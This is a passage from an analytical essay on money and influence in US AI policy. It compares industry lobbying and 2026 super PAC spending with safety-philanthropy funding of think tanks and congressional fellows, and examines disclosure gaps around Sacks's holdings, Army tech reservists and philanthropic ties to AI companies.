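Dated drafts, emails and staff interviews could settle most of the facts in the last two rows. It would also help to know how the fellow presented the choice. Tran and colleagues distinguish issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the options, from honest brokers, who widen them. An honest broker would show the senator both the broad and the narrow rule, with the best objections to each. An issue advocate who brings only the narrow rule hasn't necessarily captured anyone, since other aides may know the alternatives, but they may not if the office has no other AI expert.

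Intent is harder to judge if the donor never mentioned the rule but the nonprofit chose the fellow for sharing the donor's priorities. Nobody gave an instruction, yet the narrow draft was a predictable result of the selection. This is evidence that the donor wanted to influence policy in general, but weaker evidence that it wanted this rule. A single rule also wouldn't show that regulation was "repeatedly" directed away from the public interest. The charge of capture would be much stronger if fellows from the same programme narrowed bills in the same way in five offices.

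Now suppose complete records show the worst case for the donor: the donor wanted the narrow rule, the fellow delivered it, and the senator would otherwise have adopted the broad one. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could still say that the public gained, because the agency would concentrate on the one harm that no one could undo. An AI ethics researcher could say that people whom AI already harms had lost a protection, and Sacks might oppose both versions of the rule.

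Carpenter and Moss deliberately don't choose between the two usual definitions of the public interest: the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics. Neither resolves this case. Polls show that many Americans worry about AI, but not that they would prefer the narrow rule to the broad one. A cost-benefit calculation would depend heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which the critics dispute. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for the public interest in the statutes Congress has passed. This helps in judging an agency that enforces an existing law, but not much when the fellow is drafting the law.

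Tim Stretton's proposal to keep fellows away from issues in which their funder has a policy interest does not require anyone to prove capture, because it is a rule about conflicts of interest. A senator could take a fellow off the reporting rule just as a judge steps aside from a relative's case, without proof of bias. The drawback is that the office might lose the only person who understood the rule.

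## Industry and safety-philanthropy spending compared

An obvious reply to concerns about donor capture is that the AI industry spends far more. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, went further in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from Tim Stretton's group, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). He said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

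That can't be literally true, because groups that want more regulation spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. Industry clearly spends much more on lobbying. It is less clear that it spends much more on elections, and it probably doesn't on placements in government.

### Federal lobbying

Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

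The $130 million is too high in some ways and too low in others as a measure of what AI companies pay to influence AI policy. Lobbying firms don't have to say how much of a client's fee was for AI, so a filing that mentions AI alongside five other subjects counts in full. The search terms also included "robotics", "big data" and "smart glasses". Some clients were lobbying against the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection, paid lobbyists more than $1 million, and a songwriters' group paid more than Anthropic did. But the figure leaves out the companies' own lobbying staff. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying of every kind in 2025, and Amazon $17.89 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. These totals can't simply be added to the $130 million, because they cover many issues besides AI and may include some of the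 same fees.

Counting lobbyists gives a similar picture. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for the watchdog group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 of them, Microsoft 63, Meta 55, the software company Intuit 51 and Amazon 48. Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings. Unions, universities and all advocacy organisations shared the other 18%, so safety groups must have had much less. However, these figures count someone who worked mostly on taxes and mentioned AI in one filing the same as someone who worked only on AI.

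Spending has risen again in 2026. Eleven large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying between January and June, 10% more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). POGO put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter at about $7.5 million, up 61% from the same quarter of 2025. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

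The 2026 figures are not fully consistent. POGO says the three companies spent 23% more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same companies total only $4.4 million. The two groups may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently. The Bloomberg figures have a similar problem. In *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, Oprysko (2026) reports AI-related lobbying revenue of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% in a year. That implies about $39 million for early 2025, more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government had called a record for the end of that year. Bloomberg Government must have changed its method or its data, so the two figures can't be used to show a trend.

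None of this changes the main conclusion, because safety groups spend so little on lobbying. Truthout reports that groups concerned with AI risk, civil rights and democracy typically spend in the low six figures, while large defence and technology firms spend millions. If 20 safety groups each spent $300,000 a year, their total would be $6 million, about what Meta spends in three months. Even if only a quarter of the $130 million concerned AI rules, industry's outside lobbyists alone would have received more than five times that total.

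The imbalance was different when the fellowships began, though. Four years ago, according to Issue One, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists. Open Philanthropy introduced its first fellows in the summer of 2022, so its experts were arriving in Washington when the newest AI companies had barely started to lobby. Microsoft, Meta and Google were already there, and Tanglis and O'Grady count more than 1,300 lobbyists on AI issues that year. Still, the industry's spending in 2026 is weak evidence of whether donors had unusual influence in 2022 or 2023.

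### The 2026 elections

AI money entered the 2026 elections mostly through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. The other network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Each network supports candidates from both parties.

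The two sides' policies differ less than their advertisements suggest. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both support some guardrails and the protection of children online. The labels "industry" and "safety" are therefore simplifications, though useful for tracking spending.

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker used for *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, November 3, 2026). The better-known total of $250 million includes $170.5 million from the cryptocurrency industry, which had its own reasons for spending.

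Other tallies differ mainly because they measure something else:

- On April 16, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).
- By June 12, Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) had counted more than $237 million raised and $54 million spent by 17 committees.
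- On September 29, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put gifts from AI companies and their leaders at over $180 million.
- On October 29, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries.

Adding these figures together would count the same dollars several times. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* that a gift appears when the donor makes it, again when a committee receives it, and a third time when the committee buys an advertisement.

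Leading the Future and Public First appear to have spent about the same on the primaries, which one would not expect if industry money were far larger. Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million by June 22, according to an NPR story on WYSU (2026), while an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, puts the figure at $26.3 million. Subtracting either from Sledge's $50.7 million leaves roughly $24 million to $27 million for Public First, though this is only an estimate because the dates don't match exactly.

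Stan reports that Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) counted $7.4 million through October 26.

Industry's advantage was larger in available money than in money spent on candidates. Leading the Future still had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and it ended the cycle with just over $20 million. Meta had put $65 million into two more committees, which were dormant when *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* described them. Innovation Council Action, another group that favours deregulation, pledged around $100 million, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Unspent money can still have an effect, since a legislator may drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target.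 That effect would be very hard to measure, and comparing advertising budgets would miss it.

Neither network got much for its money in November. Most Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was for Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts AI spending for Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Public First's network spent $600,000 against a Colorado congressman who lost his seat, but it also spent $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama Republican who later lost the general election.

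### The New York primary

The largest fight was over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York bill regulating AI. Leading the Future attacked him, while Public First and several smaller groups supported him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher on June 23.

The pro-regulation side spent more than twice as much as its opponents. Transformer's final estimate, which AIChief reports, was $19.4 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so a bias towards its donor's cause would be unlikely to lead it to exaggerate the spending for Bores.

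Published tallies of spending on this race range from under $10 million to more than $27 million. The lowest, an early June snapshot in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, shows $5.50 million for Bores and $4.17 million against. Much of the money came later. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists repeated digital advertising purchases of $294,142 each by Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, in the week before the vote. By June 26, Fortune (2026) was reporting a total of $27 million, which matches Transformer's final estimate.

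Sledge's figure from October 29 is lower, at $21.3 million, because it covers only the two main networks. It leaves out groups such as You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and the Guardrails Alliance, a self-described group of workers and activists. Stan's figures from November 5, about $15 million from Public First and more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future, come to about $23 million, which is still almost $2 million more than Sledge's total for the same networks. Several entries in the list of purchases are identical, so one tally may have left out apparent duplicates that another included.

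It is hard to say which side's spending achieved its aim. Bores won't be in Congress, as Leading the Future wanted. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...", according to Bot Mutiny. The race makes it harder to infer influence from spending, because the side backing Bores spent more and lost, while Leading the Future may have helped to elect someone with similar views to his.

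### Think tanks and government placements

Safety philanthropy spends most of its policy money on research centres, advocacy groups and training rather than on lobbyists or elections. The largest grants described so far are Open Philanthropy's to CSET in 2019 and 2021, totalling $97 million. Spread over six years, that would be about $16 million a year for one think tank, far more than the safety groups spend on lobbying.

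Such grants aren't directly comparable with a year of lobbying, because a grant may pay for several years of work and CSET studies other technologies besides AI. The $336 million that AlgorithmWatch counts for alignment research is much larger, but it mostly pays for attempts to make AI systems behave as intended. Such work can lend prestige to the donor's views, but studying the inside of a neural network isn't lobbying.

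Coefficient Giving may soon spend much more. According to Mizell, it was considering a $1 billion push on AI in September 2026. Spread over five years, that would average $200 million a year, more than lobbying firms' total AI-related income in 2025. Much of the money might go to technical research, so not all of it would compete with lobbyists. Even so, it will probably become harder to defend the donor on the grounds that its budget is relatively small.

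AI companies also fund universities and policy groups, but there seems to be no reliable total to compare with Coefficient Giving's grants. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned this funding as a route to influence, which suggests that it matters but doesn't show how much companies spend. Counting it as zero would understate industry spending.

Safety philanthropy probably spends more than industry on placements in the US government, because of Good Ventures' support for Horizon. Horizon planned to train and place 35 people in 2026. If each earned the $130,000 a year it offers ordinary fellows in its next cohort, their salaries would total about $4.6 million a year. The clearest corporate equivalent is Meta's $1 million grant for AI experts in the UK government. American companies may pay for placements through broader fellowships, but no such spending on Horizon's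 scale is publicly known.

Companies could afford to fund fellowships. The $130 million that lobbying firms earned in 2025 would pay 1,000 fellows $130,000 each, far more fellows than Horizon has ever placed. Companies have presumably found other ways to reach officials, or think an office would be more wary of a fellow whose salary came from Meta.

### Which side Anthropic is on

Anthropic sells AI models and competes with OpenAI, so it is part of the industry, but it also pays for campaigns to regulate AI. WYSU reports that in February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit linked to the Public First super PACs, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". A July Reuters report, which Sledge cites, also describes a $20 million donation, which may have been a second gift. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1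 million himself.

Anthropic said its gift to Public First Action could be used only to educate the public about AI policy, not for elections. But if Public First Action would have paid for that education anyway, the gift freed the same amount for other uses. The nonprofit had passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC by July, according to Axios. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that the nonprofit had also received $30 million from donors it doesn't have to name. Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-leads Public First, said employees of OpenAI and Google were among the nonprofit's donors, according to the article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

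The table shows how much depends on where Anthropic goes. It assumes only one $20 million gift.

| Channel | Industry, including Anthropic | Safety side, without Anthropic | If Anthropic joins the safety side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | $41.8 million | Perhaps $3 million, on a generous guess | $38.2 million against about $6.6 million |
| Gifts to election groups, 2026 cycle | Over $180 million | About $30 million, from unnamed donors | About $160 million against $50 million |
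| New York 12th District primary | About $23 million | About $4 million | About $8 million against $19 million |
| Think tanks and advocacy | Unknown | $97 million to CSET (2019 and 2021), $5.5 million to RAND (2023), $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety (2022) | No known change |
| Government placements | Unknown in the United States | $11.8 million to Horizon (2023) | No known change |

Industry still spends far more on lobbying either way. Anthropic spent only about $3.6 million in the first half of 2026, based on $1.6 million for the first quarter from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and $1.97 million for the second from Issue One. That was more than OpenAI's $2.2 million, so comparing only those two companies would give the false impression that the side favouring regulation was spending more.

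Moving Anthropic from the industry side to the safety side cuts industry's lead in election gifts from about six to one to about three to one. If the July report describes a second gift, and Campaign Legal Center included it, the ratio falls to two to one. In the New York race, industry was heavily outspent if Anthropic counts as safety, but if it counts as industry, AI companies and their investors paid for nearly all the spending on both sides, as Lasher's speech implied. Both descriptions of the race exaggerate a little because they treat all of Public First's money as Anthropic's.

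Anthropic doesn't fit well under either the industry or the safety label. In the second quarter its lobbyists worked on AI safety standards and export controls, but also on Defense Department purchasing and AI in health care, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It also belongs to the Data Center Coalition alongside OpenAI, Tanglis and O'Grady note. A company can want both strict safety rules and government contracts. Ideally, each dollar would be classified by its purpose. This is roughly possible for campaign advertisements but not for lobbying, because the filings don't break down spending by issue.

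Counting Anthropic on the safety side also doesn't make it a philanthropy. Its gifts came from a company with products to sell, not from Dustin Moskovitz, although he was an early investor. Either classification is defensible if applied consistently, but people on both sides of the argument are tempted to switch between them. A defender of Coefficient Giving might include Anthropic in industry's billions, then cite its campaigns as proof that industry wants regulation. A critic might count its advertisements as part of a donor network, then describe its lobbying as corporate self-interest.

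Elon Musk's spending poses the same problem on a larger scale. He spent $446 million on the midterms, according to *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026). That is more than five times the $79 million from all the AI super PACs, and someone could count it as industry money because his company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. But Musk has many political interests, and there is no good reason to assume that most of the money was about AI.

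### What the money buys

The influence money buys depends on how it is spent. For $130,000, a donor can put a full-time adviser inside a Senate office for a year. The same amount might pay for a few months of a good lobbying firm, but its staff have to ask for a meeting, and the senator knows they work for a client. In New York it would have bought less than half of one block of digital advertising. Placement may well be the cheapest way to get close to a decision, so Horizon's small budget is weak evidence that its fellows lack influence.

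The comparison also leaves out influence that companies don't have to buy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Marc Andreessen all sit on the White House's AI advisory council, Issue One reports. Some of their companies spend very heavily on donations and lobbying, but officials would want to hear from the head of Nvidia even if it had never hired a lobbyist, because it makes the chips. No foundation has that kind of access. Spending totals therefore probably understate industry's influence on the executive branch, just as they understate safety philanthropists' influence inside particular congressional offices.

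### Whether "industry is bigger" answers the charge

The relative size of industry and philanthropic spending is a good answer to one accusation, that a few donors dominate American AI policy. David Sacks suggests something like this when he talks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Corporations and their trade groups account for four-fifths of AI lobbying in Washington, and the president appoints technology executives as advisers, so it is hard to see how the donors could dominate policy there.

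Industry's higher spending is a poor answer to the accusation that a donor has too much influence over a particular office. A senator might hear from ten company lobbyists about a bill and then ask the office's only AI expert, a fellow paid by a donor, which of them is right. The companies have spent far more than the donor, but the fellow's opinion might count for more than those of all ten lobbyists combined. If the fellow is biased, the companies' spending doesn't make the advice any better. Stretton's objection to fellows working on their funders' issues would be just as strong if industry spent a hundred times as much.

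The ethics researchers have even less reason to be reassured. If Truthout is right, civil rights groups lobby on the same small budgets as safety groups. They also have no super PAC network comparable to Public First. From the researchers' point of view, Congress hears from two well-funded sides, and neither says much about biased loan decisions.

A better argument behind the counter-charge is that donors offset industry's pressure. If companies are moving policy away from the public interest, money spent against them could bring it closer. Relative size matters here, because donors with much less influence than industry are unlikely to push policy too far the other way. But the argument works only where donors and companies disagree, and only if the donors' preferred rules are good. They disagree on state AI laws, but some companies and some donors want much the same policies on export controls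 and government testing, so on those issues the donors' money adds to part of the industry's pressure.

The argument also justifies funding lobbyists and open advocacy groups better than it justifies funding fellows placed in Senate offices. A senator can weigh an industry lobbyist's claims against those of another lobbyist or a group that says openly what it wants. A placed fellow is supposed to do a different job, which includes telling the senator when either side is wrong. Supporters can say that fellows also restrain industry, because an office with its own expert is harder to mislead. That is a sound reason to want the expert, but it depends on the fellow being willing to tell the senator when the donor is wrong too.

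## Whether industry influence is scrutinised less

Defenders of safety philanthropy also answer its critics by arguing that industry's influence gets less scrutiny. As a claim about the law, this is mostly wrong for lobbying, since companies must report their lobbyists in more detail than anyone must report a fellowship. The argument is more convincing for technology executives and investors who work inside the government, and for company funding of research.

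### What an outsider can find out

The table shows what an outsider can usually learn about five kinds of influence at the federal level. It uses members of the Army's Detachment 201, a reserve unit for technology executives, to represent company employees on loan to government.

| | Who pays | How much | For what issue | When it becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate lobbyist | Filings name the client | A quarterly total, not split by issue | A broad category and a short description | About three weeks after each quarter |
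| Super PAC donor | Filings name the donor, but this may be a nonprofit with secret donors of its own | The exact amount | Not stated | On a filing schedule, sometimes after the vote |
| Executive in Detachment 201 | The Army names the employer | Financial disclosures are confidential | General areas of work | The name on joining, the holdings never |
| Official with technology investments | An ethics waiver may describe the holdings | Stock trades appear only in broad ranges | The job is known, but not every decision that affects a holding | When the government releases the paperwork |
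| Philanthropy-funded fellow | The fellowship and its main donors are usually known | Pay bands and total grants | Whatever the fellow or host office chooses to tell | When the donor publishes a grant, or someone names the fellow |

Lobbying filings are weakest at identifying the issue being lobbied on. Tanglis and O'Grady explain that the filings have no category for AI, so lobbyists pick a broader one and mention AI in a free-text field. A keyword search will miss someone who wrote "energy infrastructure" and meant data centres. It will also miss work that doesn't count as lobbying. For example, a consulting firm run by a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission represents the Data Center Coalition in talks at PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 states.

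Election filings give exact sums, but voters who see an ad may not realise that its sponsor cares about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

Donors can also stay anonymous by giving through a nonprofit. At least $26 million of the funding for a group of Democratic super PACs came from a nonprofit only a few weeks old that doesn't have to name its donors, according to Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). That case had no stated connection to AI, but Public First Action, which favors more AI regulation, also received $30 million from unnamed donors.

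It is harder to find out which policies a fellow works on than which ones a lobbyist works on. A lobbyist who worked on Senator Blumenthal's plan to license advanced AI would normally have had to list the subject in a filing. When Politico asked whether Blumenthal's Horizon fellow was helping with the plan, his office wouldn't say.

The claim that industry faces less scrutiny is strongest on disclosure of funding. Good Ventures, as a private foundation, has to list its grants in a public tax return, though this can appear more than a year after the money moves. Open Philanthropy also published many grants itself. A company that gives money directly to a university or think tank has no such duty, which helps explain why nobody has a reliable total for industry's spending on research.

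### The Delaware companies

In October 2026 The Intercept found that Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation, had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. According to Bot Mutiny, the network's Republican affiliate, American Mission, paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and its Democratic affiliate, Think Big, paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. The payments were for a wide range of services, including consulting and making and placing advertisements.

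This involved money the network paid out, not donations it received. The network's filings list its largest donors, such as Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman, but not who did the work.

The Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission in May about two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. By then Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending to a company called Lantern, and American Mission had paid 94.4% of its own to another, Summit Ridge, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both companies had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the companies must be passing the work to established firms, which the law requires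 the super PACs to name. It suggests that those firms may not want the public to know they work for opponents of AI regulation, or may fear losing clients in one party if they help a network that backs both.

Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The commission hasn't settled the matter, because in October it didn't have enough members to act on complaints. Disclosure rules are much stricter for election spending than for fellowships, but for now a group that breaks them runs little risk.

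### David Sacks's investments

Sacks has been both the best-known critic of donor influence and an official with a large stake in the industry. He served as the White House's AI and crypto czar from the start of Trump's second term. He was a special government employee, a temporary post limited to 130 days of work a year. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, an NPR story carried by The Public's Radio in December 2025. That month Trump signed an executive order that Sacks had helped shape, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

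A federal official who takes part in a matter that affects his own finances may be committing a crime. The White House gave Sacks ethics waivers that allowed him to work on AI and crypto. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance".

Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments, including his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, so the job had cost him money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and concluded that he had no conflicts. The sales are some evidence that he didn't take the job only to get richer, since he could have stayed in venture capital, but they don't remove the conflict created by the holdings he kept.

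The second point is doubtful. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators examine his crypto waiver of March 2025. The waiver states that the ethics office was consulted but that the decision belonged to the agency, here the White House. The senators write that it is unclear whether the ethics office supported or opposed the waiver. A waiver also makes sense only if the official has a financial interest. At most, it means that someone judged the interest too small to affect his work.

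It was also difficult to tell whether Sacks kept to his 130 days. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) published a letter in September asking him how many days he had worked. Reuters reported that he left the post on March 26, 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee.

Sacks now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations on technology more broadly. Twelve of its 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence and is openly critical of Sacks. Still, the council is easier to observe than a czar's private meetings, because federal advisory committees must generally meet in public.

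A more recent link comes from a Utah company filing. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that opposes AI regulation, are senior executives at Craft Ventures. Craft said that it was not a donor and was not involved, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The filing doesn't contradict this, because it lists the group's directors but not its donors.

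Transformer, the outlet Hashim writes for, had already reported that the $100 million the group promised for the midterms never appeared, and that its super PAC closed without raising or spending any money. Coefficient Giving funds Transformer, so a safety donor was indirectly paying for scrutiny of its opponents. That is a reason to check the story about the directors, which is easy because the filing is public.

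The public knows more about Sacks's conflicts of interest than about those of most fellows. But disclosure did not require anyone to resolve the conflicts, and he could still work on the issues they concerned.

### Technology executives in the Army

Detachment 201 has the opposite problem. The Army says that strict rules bind its members, but outsiders can't see enough to check.

The Army created the unit in June 2025 and made four technologists from Palantir, OpenAI and Meta lieutenant colonels in the reserve to advise senior leaders part-time. Three more joined on June 10, 2026: Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, the investor Sam Pullara, and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research arm. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* notes that the seven officers' companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts.

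The Army's account of the safeguards for tech executives commissioned as officers has changed. When Military.com published *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), an Army spokesman, Steve Warren, said that the new officers were "not making acquisition decisions". In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), another spokesman said that the officers must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. He said the rules also include a legal review of each task, annual ethics training and a ban on choosing vendors.

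These safeguards are serious, at least on paper. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that Palantir's Shyam Sankar could not work on AI programmes as a reservist and had helped manage talent instead. That restriction is stricter than any Horizon is known to require, since many of its fellows are placed in their offices to work on AI.

But the executives disclose their finances on a confidential form, so a reporter can't compare an officer's shares with his tasks. Many ordinary federal employees file the same form, so the Army isn't giving the executives special treatment. The Army says the first group influenced work on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, but doesn't explain how. Palantir builds AI systems for defence agencies, so it would be useful to know who advised on what.

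Even officials who disclose publicly may not reveal much. NOTUS's *An Army Under Secretary Purchased Stock in a Major Defense Contractor* notes that government officials need only report the value of their stock trades in broad ranges. A spokesperson for the under secretary said he had followed every disclosure and ethics rule and had not dealt with SpaceX.

### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, announced the US Tech Force in December 2025. The plan was to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms in federal agencies. The programme's corporate partners include Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. The administration argues, much as Horizon's supporters do, that government needs technical people it has failed to attract.

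The government pays Tech Force members, but their past and future employers matter more. Partner companies can put forward experienced managers to serve temporarily, and a manager who hopes to return to Nvidia has a reason not to annoy Nvidia. The same worry applies to a Horizon fellow who hopes for a job at a think tank that Coefficient Giving supports. To judge either case, an outsider would need to know which agency the person works in, which decisions they are barred from and where they go next.

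### Undisclosed affiliations in a policy paper

Policymakers also rely on academic experts, whose company ties can be easy to miss. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article in which 17 authors argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting rules that are hard to reverse.

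The article didn't disclose that five of the 17 had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale or :probabl. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it still didn't name the companies.

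The authors' jobs were not secret, and other AI researchers would have known about most of them, but a congressional aide might not have. The aide could easily have taken the article for the opinion of 17 university researchers with no money at stake. That could affect how much weight the aide gave to a call for more evidence, which a company hoping to delay regulation would also want.

Casper and colleagues disagree with the article, arguing that governments should regulate early in ways that produce evidence, for example by making companies more transparent. Their disagreement gives them a motive to find fault, but anyone can check the affiliations. It is harder to establish how common such omissions are. Casper and colleagues cite 2020 research by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science faculty it examined had at some point worked for large technology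 companies or received money from them. If that is typical, excluding everyone with industry ties would leave few experts, so it is very important that authors disclose those ties.

One article can't show that industry-linked researchers disclose less than researchers funded by safety donors. That would require sampling policy papers from both groups and comparing each author's declared interests with their actual jobs and grants.

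### Attention from the press and Congress

Anyone can check whether industry faces weaker disclosure rules by reading the rules. It is harder to establish whether journalists pay industry influence less attention. That claim is only an impression unless someone counts the stories about each kind of influence and compares the totals with how much of that influence there is.

The claim that industry influence is scrutinised less looks doubtful, given how much reporting there has been on it. The New York Times investigated Sacks's holdings, and he hired a defamation law firm to send the paper threatening letters. Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen people about Detachment 201. Bellingcat and The Intercept examined the super PACs' advertisements and accounts.

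There are probably more news stories about industry influence, because industry lobbies much more. Counting stories per person might give a different answer. Horizon has few fellows, and Politico and the Washington Examiner have each identified offices where they worked. Thousands of people lobby on AI, and presumably few have had a national newspaper ask what they did in a particular senator's office. Both sides could therefore have some reason to feel that reporters were singling them out.

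Congress may soon look harder at the industry. Warren, who will chair the Senate Banking Committee after the Democrats' midterm victory, said in November that she planned serious investigations of companies that had cheated families and investors. She was answering a question about technology chief executives and Wall Street, not about AI lobbying in particular. A week later Aaron Reitz, a US attorney in Texas, sent her a letter demanding that she preserve records about possible investigations of people and companies associated with Trump, citing two criminal civil rights laws. *U.S. attorney warns Elizabeth Warren over probes of Trump allies* (Trapnell and Silverman, 2026) quotes his argument that Congress can't use investigations to punish Americans for exercising their First Amendment rights. A committee chair can demand documents that reporters can't get, but Reitz's letter suggests that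 using this power against the president's allies may carry legal risks.

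## Financial and personal ties between funders, placed staff and AI companies

Comparing safety philanthropy with the AI industry assumes that the two are separate, which not everyone accepts. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Tim Stretton said of Horizon's fellows, "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress", because their main donor had links to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those links did exist, but most of the formal ones from 2023 have since ended. A newer financial link, the fortune that Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away, could become much larger than any of them.

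### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the grant was not an investment and brought no shares. Open Philanthropy recommended it mainly for the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week.

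When Open Philanthropy published the grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The year before, OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). That year the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company.

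| Tie | Began | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, with a board seat for Karnofsky | 2017 | Ended: the grant ran for three years and Karnofsky left the board in 2021 |
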